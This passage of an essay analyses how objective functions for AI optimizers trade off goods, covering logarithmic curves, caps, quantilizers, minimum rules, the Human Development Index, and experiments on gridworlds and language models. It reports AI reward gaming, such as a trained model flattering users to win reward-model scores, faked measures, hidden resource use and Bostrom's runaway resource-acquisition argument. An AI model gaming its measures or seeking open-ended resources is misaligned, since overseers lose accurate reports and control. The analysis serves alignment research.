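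The third limit is that this balance is a loss for designers whose values really are linear. The logarithmic plan scores 92 on the original weighted sum, while pure beauty scores 200. After the cost collapses, the logarithmic plan scores about 20,000 out of a possible 200,000. The low elasticity that prevents a counterfeit from taking over also prevents the optimizer from taking full advantage of a real drop in cost.

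Using the same elasticity for every pair of goods may also be too crude. A designer might think happiness and friendship are poor substitutes for each other, while painting and music are good ones. The usual solution is to nest the formulas, first combining painting and music at a high elasticity and then combining the result with the other goods at a low one.

### Logarithms, geometric means and risk

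The logarithmic rule can also take the form of a weighted geometric mean, which raises each amount to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With weights of one half each, the geometric mean of 4 and 9 is √(4 × 9) = 6. The logarithm of a weighted geometric mean is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the amounts, and the larger of two positive numbers always has the larger logarithm. The two rules therefore choose the same plan when the optimizer knows what each plan will produce.

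They can disagree once chance is involved, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of an average. Suppose one plan yields 4 units each of two equally weighted goods for certain, and another gives an even chance of 1 unit of each or 9 units of each:

| | 4 of each for certain | Even chance of 1 or 9 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Average geometric mean | 4 | 5 |
| Average sum of weighted logarithms | 1.39 | 1.10 |

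An optimizer maximizing the expected geometric mean takes the gamble and one maximizing the expected sum of logarithms refuses it, even though both make the same trade-offs between the goods. The elasticity describes only those trade-offs, so a designer who has chosen it still has to decide how the optimizer should treat gambles.

The difference is greatest near zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a plan with no chance of eliminating a listed good were available, an optimizer using logarithms would refuse any plan that had such a chance, however great its likely benefit. Under the geometric mean, a world missing one of the goods scores zero rather than minus infinity. An optimizer using it would accept a 0.1% chance of a world without friendship in return for a 99.9% chance of a million units of everything.

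Programmers usually avoid infinite scores by adding a small constant to each amount before taking the logarithm. That constant determines how much the score falls when a good is lost completely. If the constant is 0.01, a hundredfold increase in one good offsets the loss of the only unit of another, equally weighted good. If it is a millionth, the increase has to be a millionfold. This seemingly technical choice can therefore determine whether a powerful optimizer would eliminate friendship to increase another good.

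The zero point of each measure matters just as much. Suppose each of the four goods already stands at 1,000 units, and the score takes the logarithm of each good's total. As with bounded values in a very large universe, the curve is almost straight over the range the optimizer can affect, so at the original costs it spends its entire budget of 100 on beauty. Spending everything on beauty is fine if the existing units are as good as new ones, but it is a serious error if they exist only because the measure starts at 1,000.

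The units of measurement don't matter under logarithms. Counting beauty in dozens subtracts the same constant from every plan's score, so it changes no decision. Under a weighted sum, or any other elasticity, the designer would have to adjust beauty's weight to keep the same decisions.

### What a wrong weight costs

Suppose two goods deserve equal weights of 0.5, and the designer sets them at 0.6 and 0.4 by mistake. Under logarithms, the optimizer spends 60% of the budget on one good and 40% on the other, instead of half on each. If people's values are logarithmic too, they lose

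0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02

That is about as bad as losing 2% of the budget. For more goods, the loss is the sum, over all the goods, of the correct weight times the logarithm of the ratio of the correct weight to the weight used. Statisticians call this sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence and use it to compare probability distributions. It does not depend on the costs of the goods.

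Much larger errors can also be tolerable. If the designer of the four-good objective gave every good a weight of 25% instead of the correct weights, the loss would be 0.11, equivalent to losing about 10% of the budget. But with two goods, setting the weights at 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.5 each would be like losing 80% of the budget. The loss grows without limit as a good's weight approaches zero, so leaving a good off the list would still be disastrous.

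Under a weighted sum, the same mistake can shift the whole budget from one good to another, as a slight change in the weight of play did earlier. If the good with the inflated weight costs 1.1 per unit and the other costs 1, an optimizer using the wrong weights spends everything on the more expensive good instead of the cheaper one.

### Where to apply the curve

After choosing a curve, a designer must also choose which quantity to apply it to. This could be the amount of a good produced in an hour, in a whole task, or on average over many tasks, and the choice can undo the curve's effect.

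Suppose again that the agent has 100 hours, each of which yields a unit of happiness or a unit of knowledge, with weights of 3 and 2. Let the value of x units be the weight times ln(1 + x). If the designer applies this formula to the total amount of each good, the agent spends about 60 hours on happiness and 40 on knowledge. If the designer instead applies it to each hour's output and adds up the results, each hour spent on happiness scores 2.08 and each hour spent on knowledge scores 1.39, so the agent spends all 100 hours on happiness. Returns never diminish in this case because the formula counts each hour's output from zero, which makes the objective a weighted sum again.

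The other choice is whether to apply diminishing returns to each episode (one complete run of a task) or to the average over episodes. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can take one of three actions, which yield 9 units of one good and 1 of another, 4 of each, or 1 and 9. With logarithms applied to each episode, the agent chooses 4 of each, because 4 × 4 is more than 9 × 1. With logarithms applied to the average, it does better to toss a coin between the two extremes. The average is then 5 of each, and 5 × 5 is more than 4 × 4, although no single episode is balanced.

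Kim and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulated taxi that had 50 steps per episode to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. The taxi served both groups every time when the curve was applied to each episode, but when the curve was applied to the average, it served only one group per episode and varied which one. In a maze with three objectives, the agent that balanced averages scored higher on average but varied much more from run to run. They also devised objectives that apply some curvature at each level, which produced intermediate behavior.

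The right level depends on whether one episode can make up for another. A taxi company that neglects one district today can serve it tomorrow. But if an episode is the entire future of humanity, no later episode can make up for a bad one, so nobody would benefit from a good average.

To balance totals, the agent must keep track of what it has already done. Kim and colleagues show this by giving their agent 2 units of the first good before it chooses. The three possible totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), whose products are 11, 24 and 27. The best action is now the one that yields 1 and 9, even though only the agent's history has changed.

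An ordinary reward function in reinforcement learning has no such memory, since it gives a fixed reward for each action in each situation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that this is a real restriction. Suppose a designer combines an agent's average returns on several rewards by some rule. A single ordinary reward can rank all possible ways of behaving as the rule does only if the ranking is that of a weighted sum, a result they compare to Harsanyi's theorem. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, no ordinary reward adds up to the logarithm of another reward's total in every possible history. (This second proof assumes that the agent counts the next step's reward at least half as much as the present one, which is nearly always so in practice.)

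For any fixed, non-random way of behaving, there is still some ordinary reward that makes it the best. Skalse and Abate require a reward to also rank all other behaviors correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. Special algorithms can optimize many of the objectives that ordinary rewards cannot express. Kim and colleagues do this by adding the running totals to the agent's description of its situation and rewarding each action by how much it raises the curved total. With ln(1 + x), the first unit of happiness then earns 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.10, and these rewards add up to exactly the score the designer intended.

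### Early tests in gridworlds

Experiments with simple agents support some of this arithmetic. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas looked for a compromise between a plain sum and a rule that counts only the worst-performing objective. The most successful function they tried converts each objective's score x, before adding, to ln(x + 1) if x is positive and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise. A score of 3 becomes 1.4 and a score of −3 becomes −19, so offsetting a single −3 takes scores of 3 on fourteen other objectives.

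They tested it in four small gridworlds where an agent earned one reward for finishing a task and another for avoiding side effects. In one, the agent delivered bottles and sometimes dropped them on the way. They mainly compared the curve with a method that gives avoiding side effects strict priority up to a threshold. The agent learned faster with the curve, mainly in the version where dropped bottles broke. In a fuller 2023 account, they reported that after training the two methods did equally well in three of the four worlds, and the threshold method did better overall in the fourth, where the agent had to push a box out of its way.

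The 2023 experiments also included a world with separate sources of food and drink. An agent with a plain sum settled at one source to avoid traveling, while agents with diminishing-returns curves moved between the two. The researchers then added gold and raised its yield in steps from 0.1 to 1.6, a sixteenfold increase. They compared their curve, which has a logarithmic branch, with an older one, −e^(−x), which levels off quickly. At the highest yield, the agent with their curve spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps on gold, and the agent with the older curve spent 40.

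The agent with the older curve visited gold most often when the yield was between 0.2 and 0.4, and less often as it rose further. The other agent's visits increased at first, then hardly changed between 0.8 and 1.6. This is roughly what the spending rule predicts. The older curve's elasticity drops below 1 once amounts exceed 1, so a good that becomes cheaper should get a smaller share, while under logarithms the share should hold steady. The match is only loose because having to travel and steadily losing food and drink make these worlds more complicated than a simple budget. Smith and colleagues also applied the curve to the agent's estimates of future reward, rather than to the reward at each step, where it would have done much less to balance the totals.

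### The Inada transformation in a language model

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) tested a similar curve on Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. They used people's choices between pairs of responses to train two copies of the model as reward models, one to score helpfulness and the other harmlessness. They then trained the language model itself to earn high scores from both, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

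A reward model's scores can be negative and have no natural zero, so the researchers could not just take logarithms. Their "Inada reward transformation" instead applies a constant-elasticity curve, which flattens as the score rises, to scores above a threshold, and a straight line with an adjustable slope to scores below it. After trying several settings on separate validation data, they put the threshold at 0, used a logarithm above it and set the slope below it at 2. A harmlessness score of 3 then counts as 1.4 and a score of 9 as 2.3, while a score of −3 counts as −6.

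Despite the name, this curve doesn't meet the last of the Inada conditions, because its slope never exceeds 2. The researchers also left the helpfulness score unchanged. The transformation therefore doesn't rule out a harmful response, but it doubles the gain in helpfulness needed to offset one. Fully offsetting a harmlessness score of −3, for example, now takes a gain of 6 instead of 3.

The baseline was a model trained on the plain sum of the two scores. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the two models' responses to test questions. It judged the transformed version more harmless in about 34% of comparisons and less harmless in 11%, and the rest were ties. The two were close on helpfulness, where the transformed version won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

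The researchers then removed each part of the curve in turn. The table shows how often the judge preferred each version to the baseline, counting a tie as half a win, so 50% means no difference.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on low scores and flattening of high ones | 61% | 52% |
| Penalty only | 57% | 59% |
| Flattening only | 57% | 27% |

Most of the benefit came from the penalty. The model lost a little harmlessness and gained more helpfulness when the flattening was removed, but its helpfulness collapsed without the penalty because it kept evading questions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues had expected the penalty to matter more, but the size of the collapse is hard to explain from the formula. Flattening the reward for harmlessness should make evasive answers less rewarding, since extra harmlessness beyond the threshold adds little. They also didn't search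 for new settings after removing each part, so flattening alone might have done less badly with better tuning.

The baseline model gamed its rewards. When asked what makes up a culture besides food, it praised the question, added a smiley face and warned that it was not a doctor. The model trained on transformed rewards talked about communities, religions and families. This suggests that diminishing returns can make some kinds of gaming less worthwhile, although they don't fix the flaws in the reward models, which were the same in both cases.

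The researchers applied the curve to each response separately, which suits harmlessness because a user who receives a harmful response isn't protected by the harmless ones. Suppose one model's responses always score 0, while another's score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 the tenth time. Their averages are equal, so applying the curve to the average would give both models the same score. Applied to each response, the curve gives the steady model 0 and the erratic one about −1.2.

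The experiment doesn't show whether the shape of the curve caused the result. If most harmlessness scores fell below the threshold, a slope of 2 would have almost the same effect as doubling the weight on harmlessness in a plain sum. The baseline weighted the two rewards equally, so a run with twice the weight on harmlessness would help distinguish these explanations.

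## Capping how much each good can count

With a logarithm or square root, more of a good always raises the score, so the optimizer never has a reason to stop. A designer can instead cap each good, so that amounts beyond some level add nothing.

A hard cap counts an amount x of a good as min(x, cap), the smaller of x and the cap. With a cap of 10, 7 units count as 7, and 7,000 units count as 10. A smooth ceiling replaces x with 1 − e^(−x/s), which climbs toward 1 without reaching it. The scale s sets how quickly it climbs, with the good counting for 63% of its maximum at x = s and 95% at x = 3s. A designer might use a hard cap or a smooth ceiling because value itself seems bounded, or as a precaution.

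### What a capped sum buys

Suppose each of the four goods has a hard cap of 10 units, with the usual weights and constant costs:

| Good | Value per unit of budget | Cost of reaching the cap | Points at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 2.0 | 5 | 10 |
| Knowledge | 1.0 | 30 | 30 |
| Happiness | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| Friendship | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | | 125 | 100 |

Below its cap, each good counts as it did in the weighted sum, so the optimizer fills the caps from the top of the table down. With a budget of 100, it fills the first three and spends the remaining 15 on 3.75 units of friendship, for a score of 87.5. With a budget of 30, it makes no happiness or friendship. With a budget of 125, it fills every cap and can't raise the score any further.

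Once the budget covers every cap, the weights no longer matter, because they affect only the order in which the optimizer fills the caps. The outcome then depends on where the designer set the caps. If the designer sets friendship's cap at 1 by mistake, the optimizer has no reason to make a second unit, however large its budget is.

Capping every good also gives the optimizer no reason to hold back. Every world with at least 10 units of each good scores 100, including one in which the optimizer has covered the planet with paintings.

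Ties at the top offer some protection against errors. Cross and colleagues consider a finite set of states in which people's values and the agent's scores both run from 0 to 1. If people rate no state as perfect, one wrong score is enough to make a strong optimizer choose the worst state. If they rate 20 states out of 100 as perfect, the agent must be wrong about at least 21 before disaster is certain, because it must score all 20 too low and score one of the worst states above them. This assumes that people's values take at least three levels. Fewer errors can still do harm. If the agent wrongly gives one terrible state a score of 1, that state ties with the 20 perfect ones, and an optimizer that breaks ties at random will pick it one time in 21.

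### Terms that never run out

Suppose the designer forgets to cap friendship. Friendship has the lowest value per unit of budget, so the optimizer first fills the other three caps, which takes 85 units. With a budget of 10,000, it then spends the remaining 9,915 on friendship. If beauty is the uncapped good instead, the optimizer spends the whole budget on beauty, because it yields more per unit than any of the others. The same problem arises if the designer caps all four goods but adds an uncapped reward of 0.001 per unit of profit to break ties. Once the caps are full, the optimizer spends the rest of the budget on making money.

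With smooth ceilings, no term ever runs out. If s is 10 for every good, the four weights add up to a ceiling of 10 points:

| Budget | Score | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.997 | 0.003 |
| 2,000 | 9.999999 | 0.000001 |

The balance is excellent. At a budget of 1,000 the optimizer makes between 76 and 90 units of each good. But it also spends the second thousand, for a gain of 0.003 points, because a tiny gain still outranks none. (On a computer using ordinary double-precision numbers, 1 − e^(−x/s) rounds to exactly 1 once x passes about 37 times s, so a smooth ceiling can turn into a hard cap by accident.)

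### The chance that a cap is still unmet

An optimizer can reach a hard cap but can rarely be certain that it has. Suppose an agent scores one point if it makes at least 10 working paperclips and zero otherwise, and each paperclip independently has a 10% chance of being defective.

| Paperclips made | Chance that fewer than 10 work |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 in 3 |
| 12 | 1 in 9 |
| 15 | 1 in 440 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.4 million |
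| 30 | 1 in 170 trillion |

A person would stop at 15 or 20 paperclips, but an agent whose objective gives it no other use for the wire will keep making them past 30.

Bostrom makes the general argument in *Superintelligence*. If an agent is asked for at least a million paperclips and makes a million, its sensors and memory might still be wrong about the count, so a sensible agent assigns some probability to having failed. Making more paperclips slightly lowers that probability and sacrifices nothing else the agent values, so it keeps making them.

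The obvious fix is to ask for exactly a million paperclips, so that making an extra one counts as failure. Bostrom replies that the agent will then repeatedly count and inspect the paperclips, and build ever more computing hardware to look for possible mistakes. It will have stopped making paperclips, but its demand for resources will still be open-ended.

The same thing happens with the four goods. Suppose every cap appears to be full, but the optimizer sees a 0.1% chance that the happiness it has produced is worthless because of a flaw it missed. Happiness is worth 40 points, so cutting that chance to 0.01% raises the expected score by 0.036. The next tenfold cut adds 0.0036. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent with full caps still has a use for more resources unless it is certain that the caps are full.

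The argument assumes that further action is safe for the agent. If a vast checking operation might break something or provoke people into switching the agent off, acting could lower its chance of success, and it would do better to stop. But these risks restrain a weak agent more than one that can work unnoticed or resist interference.

Another reply is to have the agent accept any plan with at least, say, a 95% chance of success, instead of looking for the plan most likely to succeed. Bostrom points out that the extreme plan passes this test too. The agent may well settle on a modest plan, but that depends on how it searches, since the objective no longer favors either plan.

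### Faking a capped good

Caps limit how much damage a faked measure can do. In the earlier example, the optimizer could fake a unit of happiness for 1 unit of budget, and under the plain weighted sum it spent everything on fakes. With caps of 10, it spends 10 units of budget faking 10 units of happiness, then 75 filling the other three caps with real goods. The result is worth 60 points out of 100 by the original weights. If a measure is faked, the designer now loses at most the points that good would earn at its cap, as long as the budget covers the rest.

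But the cap doesn't make the happiness real. Like multiplying the four measures, it can even lead the optimizer to produce fakes that it wouldn't have produced under the weighted sum. If faking a unit takes 3 units of resources, an optimizer with no caps still produces real beauty, but one with caps turns to fake happiness once beauty reaches its cap.

### Charging for resources

A designer could subtract a penalty for each unit of budget spent. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, the optimizer still fills all four caps, because even friendship returns 0.5 per unit. But it will spend at most 0.36 units on cutting the doubt about happiness from 0.1% to 0.01%, because that gains only 0.036. The penalty also works with smooth ceilings. At 0.01 per unit, the optimizer in the earlier example stops after spending about 252 units, however large its budget.

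The penalty on resource use has to be roughly the right size. At 0.6, the optimizer with hard caps produces no friendship. A bigger problem is that "resources used" is another measure, and the optimizer gains by lowering the measured amount, even if it doesn't use less. Stolen computing time or work done by a second agent may not be counted. An action that uses few resources can also do enormous harm, which the penalty does not discourage. And if the designer lets saving or acquiring resources count as negative use, the penalty becomes an uncapped good, and the optimizer puts whatever it has left over into acquiring more.

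### Ranges in which too much also counts against the agent

The objective can also deduct points for excess. If the target range is 9 to 11 working paperclips, making 30 to be sure of 10 risks a penalty. Roland Pihlakas, one of the researchers behind the gridworld tests of diminishing returns, argues for such ranges in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025). Homeostasis is the way an organism keeps its temperature, food and other needs within limits. Too much food harms the same need that eating serves. An objective built this way scores highest within a range instead of rising without limit, which in Pihlakas's view lowers the stakes of each good and weakens the incentive for extremes.

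This removes the motive for overproduction but does not solve Bostrom's second case, since an agent can always check again whether it is inside the range. It also suits some goods much better than others. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta apply ranges to bounded biological needs and diminishing returns to open-ended objectives. Knowledge and friendship have no obvious level at which more becomes harmful. If a designer gave happiness a range anyway and people became happier than its upper limit on their own, the agent would score points by making them less happy.

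### Searching less hard

The remaining reply leaves the value function alone and changes the optimizer. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed "quantilizers", which, as Cross and colleagues summarize them, pick from the top fraction q of actions instead of taking the single best. The designer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a competent person might take and how likely each would be. The agent ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction (say 10%), and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

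Keeping the top 10% multiplies the probability of any action by at most ten, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. This holds even if the agent's scores are badly wrong.

In the railway junction example, the agent wrongly gives the crash the highest score. Suppose a human operator sends both trains straight 60% of the time, turns one train about 30% of the time and the other about 10%, and causes a crash once in 100,000 times. The average value to people is 0.79. A 10% quantilizer based on this operator sends both trains straight almost every time, which raises the average to 0.90. It causes a crash once in 10,000 times, while a maximizer causes one every time.

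The protection depends entirely on the base distribution. If all four settings are equally likely, the crash makes up a quarter of the distribution, so the top 10% contains only the crash. A good base distribution also limits what the agent can achieve, because the agent only does things the operator would sometimes have done. Reducing q allows better results but weakens the guarantee in the same proportion. Repeated decisions also weaken it. An agent that quantilizes five successive decisions at 10% can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. The designer can avoid this by having the agent choose whole plans at once, but then needs a base distribution over whole plans.

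Even so, quantilizing answers the paperclip argument more directly than a cap does. People asked to make paperclips almost never build a continent of computers to recount them, so a quantilizer based on human behavior almost never does either. Cross and colleagues conclude from their results that designers should limit optimization pressure in a way like this, instead of relying only on training before deployment.

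### Whether language models keep to bounded objectives

So far the optimizer has pursued exactly the objective it was given, but a language model that reads a bounded objective in a prompt may not. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models released in 2024. Each run had 100 steps, and the model could see the full history of its actions and rewards, which fit easily in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).

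In the main test of bounded objectives, the model managed two internal levels, each with a target of 100. Both levels changed randomly at every step, and the model chose how much to consume for each. According to the prompt, small deviations from the target carried no penalty. The levels were independent and resources were unlimited, so the model never had to trade one off against the other. Other tests used a single level, a renewable crop, or two goods with diminishing returns. In the last of these, the model divided 10 units of harvest between the two goods at each step.

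Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate types of failure and not to rank models. Pihlakas and colleagues add that averages would mislead, since runs go wrong at different steps and some favor one objective while others favor the other. The project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, does give a verdict on each set of ten runs:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
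|---|---|---|
| One level to hold at a target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Two levels to hold at targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Two goods with diminishing returns | Failed | Failed without a hint to balance them, mostly succeeded with one |
| Renewable crop | Failed partially | Failed partially |

Some runs stayed near the targets to the end, but a model that moved far from them usually did not recover. In one run, GPT-4o-mini kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps, then began overconsuming for the second, which finished 227 above its target. In the most extreme run, its consumption for the second level rose by 5 at almost every step, from 15 to 325, and that level finished 10,978 above its target of 100. The first level stayed within about 10 of its target throughout.

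In the test with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku split one harvest 5 and 5, then the next ones 6 and 4, 7 and 3, 8 and 2, and 9 and 1. It reached 10 and 0 at step 11 and repeated that split to the end. The two totals rose from 110 and 120 to 1,076 and 154. If the score were the sum of the logarithms of the two totals, this result would score the same as an even split with a third of each total removed.

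Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble a runaway optimizer. One of their hypotheses is that developers train language models on weighted sums of rewards, which favor corner solutions. Another is that the models copy patterns in their own recent actions. The runs fit the second hypothesis better. Consumption of 15, 20, 25 and 30 is an arithmetic sequence, and so is the shift from 5 and 5 to 10 and 0. Each step of the first sequence also moved the level further from its target and lowered the reward that the model saw, whereas an optimizer would have tried to raise that reward. A later version of *BioBlue* gives pattern copying as its main hypothesis, but leaves open why the runaway behavior appears only with more than one objective.

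Either way, these models exceeded a correctly stated limit. Newer models may do better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models generally kept to their assigned goal in a simulated stock-trading task where earlier ones had drifted. But many still drifted when their context included the actions of an agent that had already drifted, as we would expect if they were copying patterns. More explicit instructions helped some models resist, as the hint about balancing did for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

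Long runs can also fail without any pull toward an extreme. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, and these failures had no clear link to how full the context window was. A designer who gives a language model a capped objective in a prompt therefore needs to test it over runs as long as those in actual use, and to read individual runs as well as the averages.

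## Requiring the goods to be present together

With a cap of 10 units on each good, a world with no friendship still scores 80 points out of 100. A designer who thinks such a world is nearly worthless needs a rule under which more of the other goods cannot make up for the missing one. The score could be the amount of the scarcest good, the product of all the amounts, or points that the optimizer earns only by supplying several goods at once.

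### Counting complete sets

The minimum scores a world by its scarcest good:

V = min(x₁/t₁, x₂/t₂, ..., xₙ/tₙ)

Each t is the target amount of a good in one balanced set, so V is the number of complete sets. If a set contains one unit of each of the four goods, it costs 5 + 3 + 4 + 0.5 = 12.5, and a budget of 100 buys 8 sets. This is the fixed-proportions rule from the constant-elasticity family. Each good's share of the budget is proportional to its cost in the set, so happiness gets 40% and beauty gets 4%. This world is worth 80 on the original weighted sum, compared with 200 if the whole budget goes to beauty.

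The weights have their intended effect only if the designer builds them into the targets. With targets of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the optimizer makes 10.7 units of happiness, 8 of knowledge, 5.3 of friendship and 2.7 of beauty. A designer can easily reverse this effect by mistake, by multiplying each amount by its weight, as in a weighted sum, and then taking the minimum. Each unit of happiness then counts four times, so the optimizer needs fewer of them and makes 5.3 units of happiness and 21 of beauty.

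Maximizing the minimum can select a balanced outcome even where the frontier curves inward. If the feasible outcomes are (10, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 10), their minimums are 1, 3 and 1, so the optimizer chooses (3, 3). Maximizing a weighted sum or a product would not lead it there.

A designer also has to specify where the goods must occur together. If the rule applies to world totals, the optimizer can put all the happiness on one planet and all the knowledge on another. Chance raises the same problem here as it did with logarithms. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with three actions, which yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the agent maximizes the minimum of the expected totals, it tosses a coin between the first two actions. If it maximizes the average of each outcome's minimum, it chooses (1, 1).

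### Products and all-or-nothing groups

Multiplying the amounts of the goods together gives zero if any good is absent. Economists call some kinds of production "O-ring", after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm* models a company of this kind, where one worker's shirking or bad luck can do major damage.

Away from zero, though, a product lets goods compensate for one another as freely as logarithms do, so halving friendship and doubling beauty leaves the score unchanged. It rules out a world with no friendship, but not one with very little. (As before, it leads the optimizer to spend a quarter of its budget on each good.)

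An all-or-nothing group adds points only when every member reaches a threshold. Developers have also grouped grading criteria for language models this way. Suppose the optimizer gets 150 points once there are at least 5 units each of happiness, knowledge and friendship, which uses 60 units of budget. Beauty is outside the group and adds its usual 1 point per unit. With a budget of 60, the optimizer completes the group, but with 59 it can't. It then makes 118 units of beauty and none of the other three goods, because falling just short of the thresholds adds no points.

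The optimizer can also neglect the whole group in favor of a good outside it. If completing the group earned 100 points instead of 150, the optimizer would put nothing into it at any budget, since the same 60 units would produce 120 points of beauty. Joining goods in a group stops the optimizer from sacrificing one of them for another, but once the designer adds the groups together, the optimizer can sacrifice a whole group as it would a single good in a weighted sum.

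### When one good holds back the rest

A rule that scores a plan low whenever any one good is lacking works badly when one good is very hard to supply or its measure is faulty. The table shows what happens to the four-good plan when that good is friendship. The amounts are listed in the order happiness, knowledge, friendship and beauty.

| Situation | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5, 8.3, 6.3, 50 |
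| Friendship costs ten times as much | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 | 5, 8.3, 0.6, 50 |
| Friendship cannot exceed 1 unit | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6.4, 10.7, 1, 64 |
| Friendship's reading is stuck at 2 | 2, 2, 0, 2 | 6.7, 11.1, 0, 66.7 |
| Friendship's reading is stuck at 0 | No guidance | No guidance |

Suppose the score is the minimum of the goods. If friendship then takes ten times as much of the budget to produce, it uses 82% of the total, and people have about a quarter as much of everything. If friendship instead cannot exceed 1 unit, the optimizer has no reason to make a second unit of anything, and its only use for the remaining 87.5 units of budget is to look for a way past the limit. Both problems are less severe when the score is the product of the goods, because increasing the other goods still raises it.

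If one reading is stuck at zero, every plan scores zero under both rules, so the objective no longer distinguishes a good world from a terrible one. If the optimizer can repair or replace the instrument, it has a strong reason to do that first, and an equally strong reason to make the replacement read high.

A softer rule than the minimum would be less sensitive to a single faulty rating. Williams tried one such rule on language models, a lower quantile, which scores a response by the rating at the boundary of its lowest third. He expected it to be less conservative than the minimum, which he thought might rule out worthwhile trade-offs. But any rule that ignores a few faulty ratings also lets the optimizer neglect a few real goods. With twelve principles, the three lowest ratings could fall to zero without changing the quantile score.

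Each good added to the list makes the minimum harder to raise. Suppose the designer adds monuments, which cost 12.5 per unit. A complete set now costs 25, so the optimizer makes only 4 of each good and spends half its budget on monuments. If monuments turn out to be worthless, that half is wasted. An optimizer maximizing a weighted sum would usually spend nothing on monuments if their weight were small. Long lists of pass-or-fail requirements have a similar weakness. If a good plan has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks, it has only a 36% chance of passing them all.

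The minimum also fails to protect a surplus of any one good. If the world already has 1,000 units of beauty and 8 units of every other good, the optimizer can turn 992 units of beauty into raw material without lowering its score. A designer who tests the rule only in a world that starts with none of these goods would not see this problem.

Under a weighted sum, the measure with the greatest weight needed the most protection from gaming. Under the minimum with equal targets, it is the measure of the good that takes the most resources to produce, because faking that good saves the most. Faking happiness with half the resources it really takes reduces the resources needed for a set from 12.5 to 10 and raises the score from 8 to 10. Doing the same with beauty raises the score only to 8.2. The goods that take the most resources may well be the hardest to measure, and then the rule creates the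 strongest incentive to game the least reliable measures.

### The Human Development Index

Governments and journalists have for years used a score of this kind, the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person, each converted to a number between 0 and 1 based on where the country falls between a fixed minimum and maximum. Until 2010 the index was the average of the three numbers, but it is now their geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

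UNDP (2010) explained that poor performance in any dimension would now show directly in the index, with "no longer perfect substitutability across dimensions". In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research for the UNDP's report, gives the example of a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic. The country should give health more emphasis than before, but a plain average counts an extra year of life the same however low life expectancy has fallen.

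Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, add a technical reason for using the geometric mean, which is that changing the units leaves the rankings unchanged, as it does under logarithms. Taking the minimum, by contrast, would lead the optimizer in the four-good example to make 67 units of beauty instead of 8 if beauty were counted in dozens. But they point out that the geometric mean makes the choice of zero important, because a country at the minimum on one component scores zero overall. They treat these minimums as subsistence levels, below which a society could not be expected to survive. The 2010 index set them at 20 years for life expectancy and $163 for income.

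The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw but objected to what replaced it. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income per person would make up for losing one year of life expectancy. It was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest figure was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. Zimbabwe could therefore have raised its score with a policy that cut life expectancy by a year and raised average income by 52 cents.

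The formula shows where such a small number comes from. On the 2010 scale, the income that offsets one year of life is approximately

income × ln(income/163) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

In a country with an average income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, losing a year of life expectancy lowers the health number by about 4%. Gaining 50 cents raises income by only 0.3%, but income is so close to its minimum that the income number also rises by about 4%, and the two changes cancel out in the geometric mean. Under a plain average with the same minimums and maximums, it would take about $19 to offset the lost year. Lowering the minimum income from $163 to $100 looks like a technical choice, but it would raise the amount needed under the geometric mean about eightfold, to roughly $4.

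Rodríguez replied that the index measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to pursue lives they value. Extra income expands those opportunities a great deal in a very poor country and hardly at all in a rich one, so he expected the ratio to be large. He added that societies may also value things other than capabilities, and that the new formula had lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average.

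In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) answered that imperfect substitution does not require these trade-offs, and recommended an index devised by Satya Chakravarty. A later paper, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that Chakravarty's approach gives more sensible trade-offs but that the official index gives more sensible rankings.

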